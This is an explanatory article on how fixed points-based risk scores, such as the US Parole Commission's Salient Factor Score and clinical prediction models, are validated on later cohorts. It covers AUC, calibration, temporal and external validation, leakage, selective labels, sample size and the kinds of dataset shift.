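# Fixed risk scores on later cohorts and new cases: how they are validated, how they age, and whether they can rank new AI models

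## What a fixed risk score claims about a new case

A fixed risk score is a scoring rule whose items and weights stay the same once it is built. Its makers start with a development cohort, a group of past cases whose outcomes they already know. They look for facts associated with the outcome and assign points to each. Anyone can then add up the points for a new prisoner or patient and read off a risk. Parole boards use such scores when deciding whom to release, and doctors use them to estimate the chance that a disease will come back. AI researchers do something comparable when they place a new model on a scale fitted to earlier models. The new case usually belongs to a later cohort, whose members entered prison, fell ill or were born after those in the development cohort. Researchers need data from the later cohort to tell whether the points still work, and the answer depends a good deal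 on how they interpret the score.

### Building a points score

The US Parole Commission's Salient Factor Score is a convenient example because its full calculation fits on one sheet of paper. Tools of this kind go back to the parole tables that Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, drew up for Illinois in the 1920s. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes them as the first such tools that a parole system adopted to help it make decisions. The version of the Salient Factor Score that took effect in April 1977 has seven items. The Commission's researchers built it on a random sample of 2,497 prisoners who left federal prison in 1970.

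| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Prior convictions | none 3; one 2; two or three 1; four or more 0 |
| Prior commitments to custody | none 2; one or two 1; three or more 0 |
| Age at the behaviour that led to the first commitment | 26 or older 2; 18 to 25 1; 17 or younger 0 |
| Current offence involved car theft or cheques | no 1; yes 0 |
| Parole ever revoked, new offence on parole, or probation violation this time | no 1; yes 0 |
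| History of heroin or opiate dependence | no 1; yes 0 |
| At least six months of work or full-time school in the last two years at liberty | yes 1; no 0 |

Totals run from 0 to 11, and a high total means low risk, the reverse of what the name "risk score" suggests. For example, a man serving a sentence for forging cheques might have two prior convictions, one of which sent him to prison for something he did at 20. He gets 1 point for his convictions, 1 for the earlier commitment, 1 for his age at the time, 1 for never having broken parole or probation, and 1 for having no history of opiate dependence. He gets nothing for the current offence because it involved cheques, and nothing for employment because he had no steady work before his arrest. His total is 5, which makes him a "fair" risk under the Commission's four bands of poor (0 to 3), fair (4 and 5), good (6 to 8) and very good (9 to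 11).

The risk in "fair risk" is that of an unfavourable outcome after release. The researchers followed each prisoner for two years and counted the outcome as unfavourable if an arrest in that time led to a conviction and at least 60 days in custody, or if the prisoner went back to prison for breaking the conditions of release, absconded, or died while committing a crime. Among the 4,646 prisoners in the Commission's two samples, from 1970 and from 1971–72, 71.2% had a favourable outcome. The rate was 87.3% for those with no prior conviction and 64.1% for those with four or more. The score gets its predictive power from differences of this size.

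*Parole Decision-Making* (Hoffman and Beck, 1974) describes how the items in an earlier version were chosen. That version had nine items, also adding up to 11 points, and its construction sample was 902 people who left federal prison in the first half of 1970. Hoffman and Beck tested 66 variables from the prison files against the outcome, one at a time, and kept the statistically significant ones. They then removed more by judgement. They dropped prior arrests without a conviction because it seemed unfair to hold them against a prisoner, escape history because it was too rare, and some items because they largely repeated others, as the longest job a man had held did with his recent employment.

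The weights are cruder than the list of items, since a clerk only adds ones and twos. Hoffman and Beck knew of methods such as multiple regression, which estimate a separate weight for every item, but chose not to use them. Earlier comparisons had found that those methods fit the construction sample more closely but lost more accuracy on new cases, so simple addition did about as well on those cases. Simple addition also leads to fewer clerical mistakes.

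### Two meanings of "static"

The word "static" is common in writing about such tools and has two meanings. It can describe an item that cannot fall with time or treatment, such as a person's number of prior convictions. The Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments in Correctional Settings* (2013) uses it this way when it puts the Salient Factor Score among the tools that rest mainly on "historical and static factors", such as sex, age and criminal history. *Misdemeanor Populations Risks Needs* (2018) lists eight standard risk factors, among them criminal friends, trouble at work and substance abuse, and counts only criminal history as static. People also call a score static when they mean that nobody updates the rule.

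A pretrial tool from Indiana shows how much the two meanings differ. The form in the *Indiana Risk Assessment System* (2010) has seven items, and a high total means high risk. A defendant gets 2 points if he had no job when the police arrested him, 1 if he worked part-time and none if he worked full-time. He gets 1 point for having moved in the past six months and 1 for illegal drug use in the same period. Suppose he was first arrested at 22, which adds 1 point because he was under 33, and he gets no points on the other three items. If he is out of work, has just moved and is using drugs, he scores 5. If the police arrest him again a year later, when he has a full-time job, a settled address and no recent drug use, he scores 1 under the same rule.

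The Salient Factor Score, by contrast, relies mostly on items that the prisoner can no longer change, but the Commission has revised the rule repeatedly, from nine items to seven and eventually to six. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) reports that in the 1998 revision the Commission gave more weight to prior commitments and to age at the offence, and dropped the drug item. Even "static" items can come to count less against a prisoner. Under the later rules, a conviction no longer counts if ten years free of custody separate it from the current offence, and a prisoner over 41 gets an extra point.

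A fixed risk score is one whose rule stays the same, even if the factors it measures can change. A score made of static factors is slow to reflect changes in a person, and the Council of State Governments Justice Center notes that tools with changeable items may do better there. But even a rule with changeable items can become less accurate if nobody updates it when the population or the world around it changes. For example, an Indiana defendant without work gets 2 points both in a boom, when nearly everyone who wants a job can find one, and in a slump.

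### A ranking and a probability

Someone who applies a score to a new case may be making one or both of two claims. The ranking claim is that this prisoner is riskier than that one. The probability claim is that cases like this one have the outcome, say, 25% of the time. In Hoffman and Beck's construction sample, 93.0% of prisoners in the "very good" band had a favourable outcome, against 77.4% in the "good" band, 60.8% in the "fair" band and 49.8% in the "poor" band. These percentages can support probability claims. Their order supports a ranking, which would be the same if every percentage were ten points lower.

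A label such as "high risk" doesn't specify a probability unless someone attaches a number to it. Stevenson and Cox offer a 45% chance of arrest within a year as an illustration. Such a number describes a group. Hoffman and Beck compare it to a forecast of a 60% chance of rain, which means that it rained on 60% of similar days.

Statisticians test the two claims separately. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) measure it with the concordance statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counting half. Guessing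 gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Riley and colleagues don't define a good value, because 0.8 may count as high where strong predictors exist and 0.6 where prediction is harder.

For the six-item Salient Factor Score, Maxfield and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 among federal offenders sentenced in 1992. This means that if we randomly pair someone who reoffended with someone who did not, the person who reoffended will have the worse score in about 73 pairs out of 100, with ties split evenly. It does not mean that 73% of the forecasts were correct. Maxfield and colleagues describe the AUC as "a probability that an offender's criminal history is able to predict recidivism", which is too loose to help much.

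*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed rates. The simplest summary is the expected/observed ratio, which is the expected number of outcomes (the sum of everyone's predicted probabilities) divided by the number that occurred. A ratio above 1 means overprediction. Because predictions that are too high and too low can cancel out, researchers also report a calibration slope, which shows whether the predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme.

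### Three bands, worked by hand

For example, an invented score sorts a development cohort of 1,000 people into three bands. The low band holds 50% of the people, and 10% of them have the outcome. The middle band holds 30%, with an outcome rate of 25%, and the high band holds 20%, with a rate of 50%. This gives the following counts.

| Band | People | Outcome rate | With the outcome | Without it |
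|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| Middle | 300 | 25% | 75 | 225 |
| High | 200 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 22.5% | 225 | 775 |

The base rate, the share of the whole cohort in which the outcome occurs, is 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%.

For the AUC, pair each of the 225 people with the outcome with each of the 775 without it. There are 225 × 775 = 174,375 pairs. The score gets a pair right when the person with the outcome sits in the higher band:

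- The 100 people with the outcome in the high band beat everyone without it in the two bands below, which makes 100 × (450 + 225) = 67,500 pairs.
- The 75 in the middle band beat the 450 in the low band, which makes 33,750.

So the score ranks 101,250 pairs correctly. Another 49,375 pairs are ties within a band (100 × 100 + 75 × 225 + 50 × 450). Each tie counts as half, which adds 24,687.5. The AUC is therefore (101,250 + 24,687.5) / 174,375 = 0.72. More than a quarter of the pairs are ties because there are only three bands.

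Hoffman and Beck's four bands held 253, 268, 266 and 115 people. With the success rates above, the same sum gives an AUC of 0.68. They reported a Mean Cost Rating of 0.36, an older measure common in parole research that equals twice the AUC minus 1.

If the three-band score sheet lists risks of 10%, 25% and 50%, the expected number of outcomes in this cohort is 500 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.25 + 200 × 0.50 = 225. The observed number is also 225, so the expected/observed ratio is 1, and the calibration slope is 1 too. Both results are unsurprising, since the score's makers took the listed risks from this same cohort.

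If every printed risk were halved, to 5%, 12.5% and 25%, each person would stay in the same band, so the AUC would still be 0.72, but the expected number of outcomes would fall to 112.5 and the ratio to 0.5. Printing 4%, 25% and 65% would be a less obvious mistake. The expected number of outcomes would be 20 + 75 + 130 = 225 and the ratio exactly 1, even though the lowest figure is much too low and the highest much too high.

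The slope shows this. It compares the printed and observed probabilities as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of the outcome divided by the chance of its absence). From the low band to the high band, the printed log-odds rise by 3.80, from −3.18 to 0.62. The observed log-odds, for 10% and 50%, rise by 2.20, from −2.20 to 0. Dividing 2.20 by 3.80 gives a slope of 0.58. Researchers generally fit a logistic regression to all the cases instead of using only the two ends, which also gives 0.58 here.

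| Printed risks (low, middle, high) | AUC | Expected/observed ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25%, 50% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5%, 12.5%, 25% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 4%, 25%, 65% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Real scores go wrong in both ways. Riley and colleagues tested a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients whose data its developers had not used. Observed deaths were within about 1% of the expected number and the AUC was 0.81, but the slope was only 0.72 because the model overestimated risk for patients with a predicted risk above roughly 20%. Their other example, a model for the return of breast cancer within five years, had a slope of 1.10, close to the ideal of 1, but underestimated recurrence overall. Observed recurrence was 1.27 times the expected figure (an expected/observed ratio of about 0.79). They advise plotting observed against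 predicted risk as a continuous curve, because a summary number or a handful of groups can hide the region where a model fails.

### What the decision requires

When the number of places is fixed in advance, the ranking is enough. Suppose a probation service has 200 places on a supervision programme to fill from the cohort of 1,000. If it takes the high band, it reaches 100 of the 225 people who would have the outcome, while a lottery would reach about 45. The service would choose the same 200 people under all three rows of the table above, so it doesn't need the percentages as long as the order of the bands still holds among the people competing for the places.

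Decisions that use a threshold depend on the percentages themselves. Suppose a clinic treats every patient whose risk is at least 20%. With the correct figures, it treats the 500 people in the middle and high bands. With the halved figures, it treats only the high band, and 300 patients with a true risk of 25% go untreated. Or suppose a court may detain someone only if reoffending is more likely than not. Nobody in this cohort meets that standard, since the rate in the high band is exactly 50%, but the sheet that prints 65% would make all 200 people in that band eligible for detention. The AUC is 0.72 with every set of figures, so it does not reveal these errors.

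Still, a probability only has to be accurate where an error could change the decision. The heart-attack model was well calibrated for risks between 5% and 10%, the range Riley and colleagues consider more relevant to treatment. They doubt that overstating an already high risk would change what a doctor does.

Parole falls somewhere in between. Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*, describes a table in which the severity of the offence and the prisoner's score band set a customary range of months in prison. A man who had forged $10,000 and scored 6 could expect 16 to 20 months, while a score of 9 or more lowered the range to 12 to 16. Examiners could depart from the range if they gave written reasons, and they did so in 16.2% of initial hearings in the first half of 1975. The table contains no percentages, but it depends on more than a ranking because prisoners were not competing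 for a fixed number of releases. The months attached to each band make sense only if people in that band fail at about the rate the Board had in mind when it set them. If that rate doubled for everyone, the forger with 6 points would still get 16 to 20 months.

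## Ways to test a score on cases it was not built on

To check whether people in each band of the parole table fail at about the expected rate, researchers have to score people whose outcomes were not used to build the score, then compare the predictions with what those people did. Riley and colleagues insist on applying the score exactly as its makers specified it, because refitting the weights first would test a different score. The test cases can come from the original cohort, another place or a later period, and each choice can expose some faults and miss others.

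Testing a score on the same cases it was built on is the weakest check. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how misleading it can be. They predicted death within 28 days among 20,207 trauma patients, using four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten variables unrelated to the outcome. A model built on all the patients had an AUC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each one on the same patients, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high, because the models had fitted chance patterns in the samples (overfitting).

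### Splitting and resampling one cohort

Researchers usually try a *random split* first, building the score on a random 70% of the cohort and testing it on the other 30%, the holdout. This can expose overfitting, but it wastes data. With 200 trauma patients, Collins and colleagues had 140 for building and 60 for testing, so they got a worse model than they would have with all 200, and a very unstable estimate of its performance. With very large samples, they learned nothing from the split that they could not learn from the full dataset. Researchers who dislike the result are also tempted to split the data again.

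*Cross-validation* makes better use of the cases. Researchers divide the cohort into groups, usually five or ten, build the score on all but one of them and test it on the group they left out. They repeat this until every group has served as the test, and average the results. The *bootstrap* estimates how much the original test flattered the score:

1. Draw people at random from the cohort, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original.
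2. Build a score on that sample, repeating every step, including the choice of items.
3. Subtract its AUC in the original cohort from its AUC in the new sample.
4. Repeat this, say, 500 times and average the differences.

If the average difference is 0.04 and the score's AUC on its development cases is 0.76, the corrected AUC is 0.72. With both methods, the final score can use every case.

All three methods draw their test cases from the same places and years as the development cases. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give an example from hip X-rays. A model for detecting fractures had an AUC of 0.78 on a random holdout. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched the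 scanner and the priority of the X-ray order. The model had apparently learned a good deal about which patients went to which machine. The random holdout didn't expose this because the same machines had produced the images in both the development and test sets.

### Five years of releases

A random split can miss change over time in the same way. Suppose a prison system releases 1,000 people a year from 2010 to 2014 and sorts them into the three bands of the earlier worked example, in the same proportions. Among people released from 2010 to 2012, the outcome rates also match that example, at 10%, 25% and 50%. Among those released in 2013 and 2014, all three rates are a fifth lower, at 8%, 20% and 40%.

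A random 70/30 split puts about the same mixture of years into both parts, so the risks found in the building cases (9.2%, 23% and 46%) also hold in the test cases, apart from chance differences. In *temporal validation*, the researchers instead build the score on cases from 2010 to 2012 and test it on cases from 2013 and 2014, which compares the old rates with the new ones.

| Design | Building cases | Test cases | Expected outcomes | Observed outcomes | Expected/observed ratio | AUC |
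|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70/30 split | 3,500 from all years | 1,500 from all years | 310.5 | 310.5 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Split by time | 3,000 from 2010–2012 | 2,000 from 2013–2014 | 450 | 360 | 1.25 | 0.71 |

The random split gives a perfect ratio, but the score built from it will overpredict by 15% in 2015 if rates stay at their 2014 level. The researchers could find this problem by breaking down the random holdout by year, but they would then be comparing periods, as the time split does. The AUC would barely reveal the problem under either design.

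The time split is also limited, because it shows that outcomes became rarer but not why, or whether rates will fall again in 2015. If the change had come in 2014 instead of 2013, pooling the two test years would have made it look half as large.

*TabReD* (2024), a set of real data tables for testing machine-learning methods, compares random holdouts with holdouts from a later period. It warns that random holdouts can give overly optimistic results, and finds that the ranking of methods also changes with the kind of holdout.

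Collins and colleagues advise against splitting data by time when building a model. A score built on the older years may be out of date from the start, while building on the newer years leaves only historical patients for the test. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) also finds that splitting by time generally gives worse performance than splitting at random, and investigates the lag after the training data as a possible cause. This is a good argument against leaving out the newest cases when building a score, but it doesn't apply to testing an existing score, which takes no data away from building. A team with five years of data can also split it by time to learn how fast things are changing, then build the final score on all five years.

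### One site or one year at a time

*Geographic validation* tests a score in hospitals, prisons or regions that supplied none of its development cases. It can show whether the score depends on local equipment, patients or record-keeping. If the new cases come from the same years as the development cases, it may miss a change that affected every site at once.

*Internal-external validation* repeats this test for every site. Researchers leave out one site at a time, build the score on the others and test it on the one they left out. Researchers did this with regions of Britain for a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. In the eight regions outside London, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.77. A separate test on 8,239 London patients also gave 0.77. This is good evidence that the model ranks patients about equally well across Britain, but all the patients fell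 ill in the same early phase of the pandemic. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024), a paper on sample size, says the model needs another test now that vaccines and other interventions are available.

Researchers can also leave out a year at a time instead of a site. This shows whether the years differ, but most rounds use later cases to predict earlier ones, and a parole board has no later cases to use. *Rolling-origin testing* avoids this by building the score only on cases from before the test year. Researchers build the score on 2010 cases and test it on 2011 cases, then build it on 2010 and 2011 and test it on 2012, and so on. The next table gives the expected/observed ratio for each test year in the invented prison system.

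| Test year | Score built once, on 2010 | Rolling origin | Leave one year out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | – | 0.90 |
| 2011 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2012 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2013 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| 2014 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The rolling-origin figure improves in 2014 because the data used to build the score now include some of the newer cases. The rolling-origin column therefore measures the performance of a score rebuilt every year, and would overstate the performance of one that nobody updates. For a fixed score, the relevant column is the one with a single set of weights.

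### Waiting for the outcomes

The most convincing test is *prospective*, meaning that researchers fix the items, weights, cut-offs, outcome definition and analysis plan before they start collecting cases. Nobody can tune the score to outcomes that have not happened yet. The test also shows whether staff can record the items properly when a decision is being made, since a tidy historical dataset may hide problems with recording.

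Riley and colleagues note that prospective studies make it easier to get high-quality data but can be slow and expensive. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors see the scores and successfully treat high-risk patients, they prevent some of the predicted events, so an accurate model appears to overpredict. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the scores without showing them to anyone, if withholding them is acceptable.

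Every temporal test of a long-term outcome involves a delay, even when the records already exist. Suppose the outcome in the invented prison system is a new conviction within three years. Follow-up for someone released on 31 December 2014 lasts until the end of 2017, so a researcher who tests the 2014 cohort in January 2018 is studying people released three to four years earlier. The wait is longer if court records arrive late. Even the yearly revalidations of the US federal prison system's risk tool rely on people released years before.

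The delay also affects building the score. Follow-up for the 2010 to 2012 cohort ends in December 2015, so the score can't be used before 2016. By then its predicted risks are already 25% too high for current releases, because the rates fell in 2013. This can't be confirmed on the full three-year outcome until the end of 2016, when follow-up ends for the 2013 cohort, the first with the lower rates.

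Measuring the outcome over a shorter period gives an earlier warning. In January 2018 the researcher could already count convictions within one year among people released in 2016. This tests the printed three-year risks only indirectly, since a fall in early convictions may mean that people reoffend less or just later.

### How researchers spoil a holdout

A holdout gives a fair test only if nothing about its cases influenced the score. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) say in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting standard for medical prediction studies, that test data should be distinct from the data used to train a model, tune its settings or choose between models. Researchers can break this rule without noticing, for example by searching all five years for items associated with reconviction, keeping the best seven, and then estimating the weights on 2010 to 2012 alone. The choice of items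 would still reflect what happened in 2013 and 2014. This is *leakage*, the use of information that would not have been available at the time of prediction.

Leakage can also occur within a single case. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that doctors use before an operation to predict death within 28 days. The model must not include anything recorded during or after the operation, however well that predicts death. A parole score that used conduct during supervision would have the same fault, since the board decides before supervision begins.

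Using the same holdout repeatedly can also spoil it. With 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the outcome, an AUC of about 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a score, all with a true AUC of 0.70, and reports the best result. If the versions' errors were independent, the reported AUC would average about 0.74. Real versions share most of their items and are tested on the same people, so the gain is usually smaller, but it is still due to chance and disappears in the next cohort.

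A score can also appear less accurate when the definition of the outcome changes. If a later researcher tested the Salient Factor Score by counting every arrest, instead of only those that led to a conviction and custody, the outcome would be more common and the score would seem to underpredict, even if people behaved as before. Changes in how cases are recorded can have the same effect even when the definition stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium in which the recorded rate varied widely because some hospitals checked patients once a day and others more often, and their assessment methods differed. A team comparing two cohorts therefore needs to know how cases were identified in each.

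### Outcomes that nobody observes

Sometimes an earlier decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain this problem, known as *selective labels*. Pretrial scores are supposed to predict outcomes such as whether a defendant will return for trial, but a court can observe this only if the defendant is released.

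Waiting longer doesn't help here. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes doesn't estimate what its makers intended. They want to know how likely a defendant is to miss court, but the model can only estimate how likely he is to miss court if he is the kind of defendant whom a judge would release.

The difference can be large because judges see things the score leaves out. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) treats as the central difficulty that an unrecorded fact may affect both the release and the outcome. For example, a judge might release a defendant with a bad record because his employer came to court to vouch for him. Released defendants in the high-risk band would then be safer than the band as a whole.

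Suppose a score gives a 50% risk of missing court to 1,000 defendants in its high band. Judges release 400 of them, and 120 miss court. That rate of 30% is well below the predicted 50%, but nobody knows what the 600 detained defendants would have done. The rate for the whole band could be anywhere from 12%, if all of them would have appeared, to 72%, if none would have. The prediction would be exactly right if 380 of the 600 would have missed court.

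More lenient judges can narrow this range. Suppose another group of judges receives 1,000 similar defendants, releases 900 and sees 430 fail to appear. Only 100 outcomes are missing, so the rate for the band must lie between 43% and 53%. The comparison depends on the two groups of judges receiving the same kinds of defendant, so researchers look for courts that assign cases more or less at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier bail studies that used such differences in leniency. It also describes a method that fills in a bad outcome wherever several decision-makers consistently reject the same kind of case, which works only if the decision-makers were right.

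Researchers need stronger assumptions to get a single figure instead of a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, release is unrelated to what they would have done if released, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The employer who vouches for a defendant breaks the first assumption. Rules such as New Hampshire's, under which a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for pretrial release, could violate the second.

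### How many outcomes a test needs

Even a well-designed test can be too small. For the ratio of observed to expected outcomes, the precision depends mainly on the number of people who had the outcome. Riley and colleagues' sample-size formula can be rearranged to give the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

standard error = √((1 − base rate) / number of outcomes)

With 100 outcomes and a low base rate, the standard error is close to √(1/100), or 0.1. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way on the logarithmic scale, so it runs from e^(−0.196) = 0.82 to e^(0.196) = 1.22 times the estimate, or from about 18% below it to 22% above it. The same percentages apply to the expected/observed ratio, because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm.

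A study with 100 outcomes and a ratio of exactly 1 can't rule out overprediction or underprediction of about a fifth. At a base rate of 2%, reaching 100 outcomes takes 5,000 people. Halving the standard error takes four times as many outcomes. With 400, the interval runs from about 9% below 1 to 10% above it.

In the invented prison system, the 2013 and 2014 releases produced 360 outcomes and a ratio of 1.25. The interval is 1.14 to 1.37, so chance is unlikely to explain the overprediction. A system a tenth the size would have 36 outcomes and an interval of 0.93 to 1.68, so its researchers might be unable to tell the same real decline from noise.

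Checking the predicted probabilities across the whole range takes more cases than checking the total number of predicted outcomes. Riley and colleagues simulated 100 validation studies of the covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 outcomes, in which the model was perfectly calibrated. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk still ranged from about 0 to 30% across studies. They calculated that a proper study would need 347 patients for the AUC, 423 for the observed/expected ratio and 949, including 408 with the outcome, for the calibration slope. A common rule of thumb is to include 100 or 200 people with the outcome and as many without it. They treat this as only a starting point, because the right number also depends on how widely the predictions are spread.

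### What current guidance asks for

The BMJ series that includes these medical papers treats building a model and testing it later as separate steps. Collins and colleagues advise developers to use all their data, check for overfitting with the bootstrap or cross-validation, and use internal-external validation where there are several sites. Tests on new data should follow as separate studies, preferably by independent researchers, in the population where the model will be used. They criticise journals that demand an external validation in the paper announcing a model, because this encourages small tests on convenient data. They also suspect that unfavourable results often go unpublished, which would make the published record too favourable.

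The TRIPOD+AI checklist covers how to report this work. Its 27 items apply to simple points scores and machine-learning models alike, and several of them address the problems described above. Researchers should report:

- when they recruited participants and when follow-up ended;
- how they defined the outcome, over what period, and how and when they assessed it;
- how they arrived at the sample size, and how many participants had the outcome;
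- how the test data differ from the development data in setting, eligibility, outcome and predictors;
- measures of performance with confidence intervals, and any recalibration they carried out;
- where to find the study protocol and registration, or a statement that there was none.

With these details, a reader can work out how old the test cohort is and whether the definition of the outcome has changed since the score was built. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) adds a system for scoring how completely a study reports them. A complete report can still describe a poor test, and TRIPOD+AI warns against using the checklist to judge a study's quality.

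## Three kinds of change between cohorts and what each does to a score

In the invented prison system, the split by time showed that outcomes became rarer after 2012, but not why. In a real system, the courts might have started sending different kinds of people to prison, or the same kinds of people might have started reoffending less. These two changes have different effects on a score's ranking and its probabilities, so researchers need to know which one happened before correcting the score.

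### Which part of the data moves

Let x stand for the facts that a score uses, or just the band it puts someone in, and y for the outcome. P(x, y) is the share of the cohort with each combination of the two. It can be factored in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

In the first version, P(x) is the share of people in each band and P(y | x) is the outcome rate within a band. In the second, P(y) is the base rate, and P(x | y) describes how people with the outcome are spread over the bands, and likewise people without it. The three shifts differ in which term changes:

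- In a *case-mix shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. A prison might receive more people with long records, while people with any given record reoffend as often as before. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift.
- In a *base-rate shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. An infection might become more common while the patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. Other names are label shift and prior probability shift.
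- In a *relation shift*, the link between the facts and the outcome changes, so P(y | x) moves in a way that a new base rate can't explain. A history of opiate dependence might stop predicting reoffending, for example. This is also called concept shift or concept drift.

The definitions are easy to confuse because a change in one factorisation usually shows up in the other. If a prison receives more people with long records, its base rate of reoffending rises even though nobody's risk has changed. A change in the base rate is therefore not enough to establish a base-rate shift as defined here.

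Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, point out that a case-mix shift and a relation shift can happen together. They reviewed 15 studies of medical models affected by change over time. Eight reported a change in the outcome rate, three a change in case mix, two a change in the link between predictors and outcome, and two a new record-keeping system. Some reported more than one of these, and five gave no cause.

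### The three-band score under each change

The invented score from the earlier example has printed risks of 10%, 25% and 50% for its low, middle and high bands. The next table shows what happens to it in three later cohorts, each with one kind of change.

| Later cohort | True rates (low, middle, high) | Base rate | Expected/observed ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10%, 25%, 50% | 22.5% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
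| Base-rate shift: prior odds halved | 5.3%, 14.3%, 33.3% | 12.7% | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| Case-mix shift: low band removed | –, 25%, 50% | 35.0% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Relation shift: top two rates swapped | 10%, 50%, 25% | 25.0% | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The prior odds are the odds of the outcome in the whole cohort, originally 225 to 775. One way to halve them is to keep the 225 people with the outcome and double the number without it in every band. The low band then has 50 people with the outcome and 900 without, a rate of 5.3%. The printed risks add up to about 376 expected outcomes in this larger cohort of 1,775, but only 225 occur. The AUC doesn't change, because doubling the people without the outcome counts every pair twice.

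A model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy behaved similarly. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* reports that the model's AUC was 0.708 in the development cohort and 0.718 in an outside cohort where the condition was less common. In the outside cohort, the calibration slope was close to 1, but the predicted odds were nearly three times too high. That cohort had only 100 patients, 25 of them with the condition, so the AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.83.

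The case-mix example shows that a falling AUC need not mean a worse score. If the courts start giving everyone in the low band probation, the parole board sees only the other two bands. The score predicts 175 outcomes among these 500 people, and 175 occur. But the board no longer sees pairs with one person from the low band and one from the high band, which were the easy ones to rank. Of the 56,875 remaining pairs, the score ranks 22,500 correctly and ties on 26,875, which gives an AUC of 0.63.

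In the relation-shift example, the score predicts 225 outcomes and 250 occur. A researcher who looked only at the ratio of predicted to observed outcomes, 0.90, might accept the score because the 95% interval runs from 0.81 to 1.00. If the top two bands had been the same size, the ratio would have been exactly 1. But a probation service that filled its 200 places from the high band would now reach 50 people who would have the outcome, compared with 100 if it filled them from the middle band.

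The AUC doesn't measure how serious this is either. It is 0.66, which is higher than in the case-mix example, where every printed risk was correct. Most pairs include someone from the low band, and the score still ranks those people properly. An AUC from one cohort is therefore a poor standard of comparison for another cohort with a different mix of people.

Relation shifts don't always change the ranking. In the invented prison system, the rates fell by a fifth in every band, and the ranking stayed the same. When all risks move in the same direction, the ranking changes only if one band's risk passes its neighbour's. Researchers have found relation shifts in real data too, including between birth cohorts in Chicago.

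### Does the direction of cause matter?

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves two general results that match the first two examples. If only P(x) changes, a model that was perfectly calibrated for every kind of case stays calibrated, provided the new cohort contains no new kinds. If only P(y) changes, the AUC stays the same.

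He also argues that the change to expect depends on the direction of causation. In prognosis, predictors such as age and cholesterol help cause a heart attack, so P(x) typically differs between clinics. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so it is typically P(y) that differs. He would therefore expect the AUC of a prognostic model to vary more between clinics than that of a diagnostic model.

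He tested this on 1,170 external validations of 342 heart-disease models. The variance of the relative change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This supports the theory, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic. The data also contained no calibration figures, so he could test only half of the theory. He concedes, too, that many diagnostic models include predictors such as age, which are not symptoms.

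The review by Guo and colleagues fits this pattern less well. All 11 studies that checked calibration found that it had worsened, while only three of the 12 that checked discrimination found a decline. Many of these models were prognostic, and their calibration should have held if only the case mix had shifted. The outcome rates must often have changed for other reasons, such as better treatment. But the review included only studies that had tried to fix the effects of change, so it probably overstates how often calibration fails.

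A parole score is prognostic, since prior convictions come before reoffending. If its probabilities are off, researchers should hesitate to assume a pure base-rate shift, even if the score still ranks people as well as before.

### Correcting for a new base rate

When a base-rate shift has happened, the correction is simple:

new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

This follows from Bayes' rule, under which the odds for a band are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The high band contains 44.4% of the people with the outcome and 12.9% of those without it, so its likelihood ratio is 3.44. Multiplying by the original prior odds of 0.290 gives odds of 1, or a 50% risk. If the prior odds fall to 0.145, the odds for the band fall to 0.5, or a 33.3% risk. The correction assumes that the likelihood ratios haven't changed, as the definition of a base-rate shift requires.

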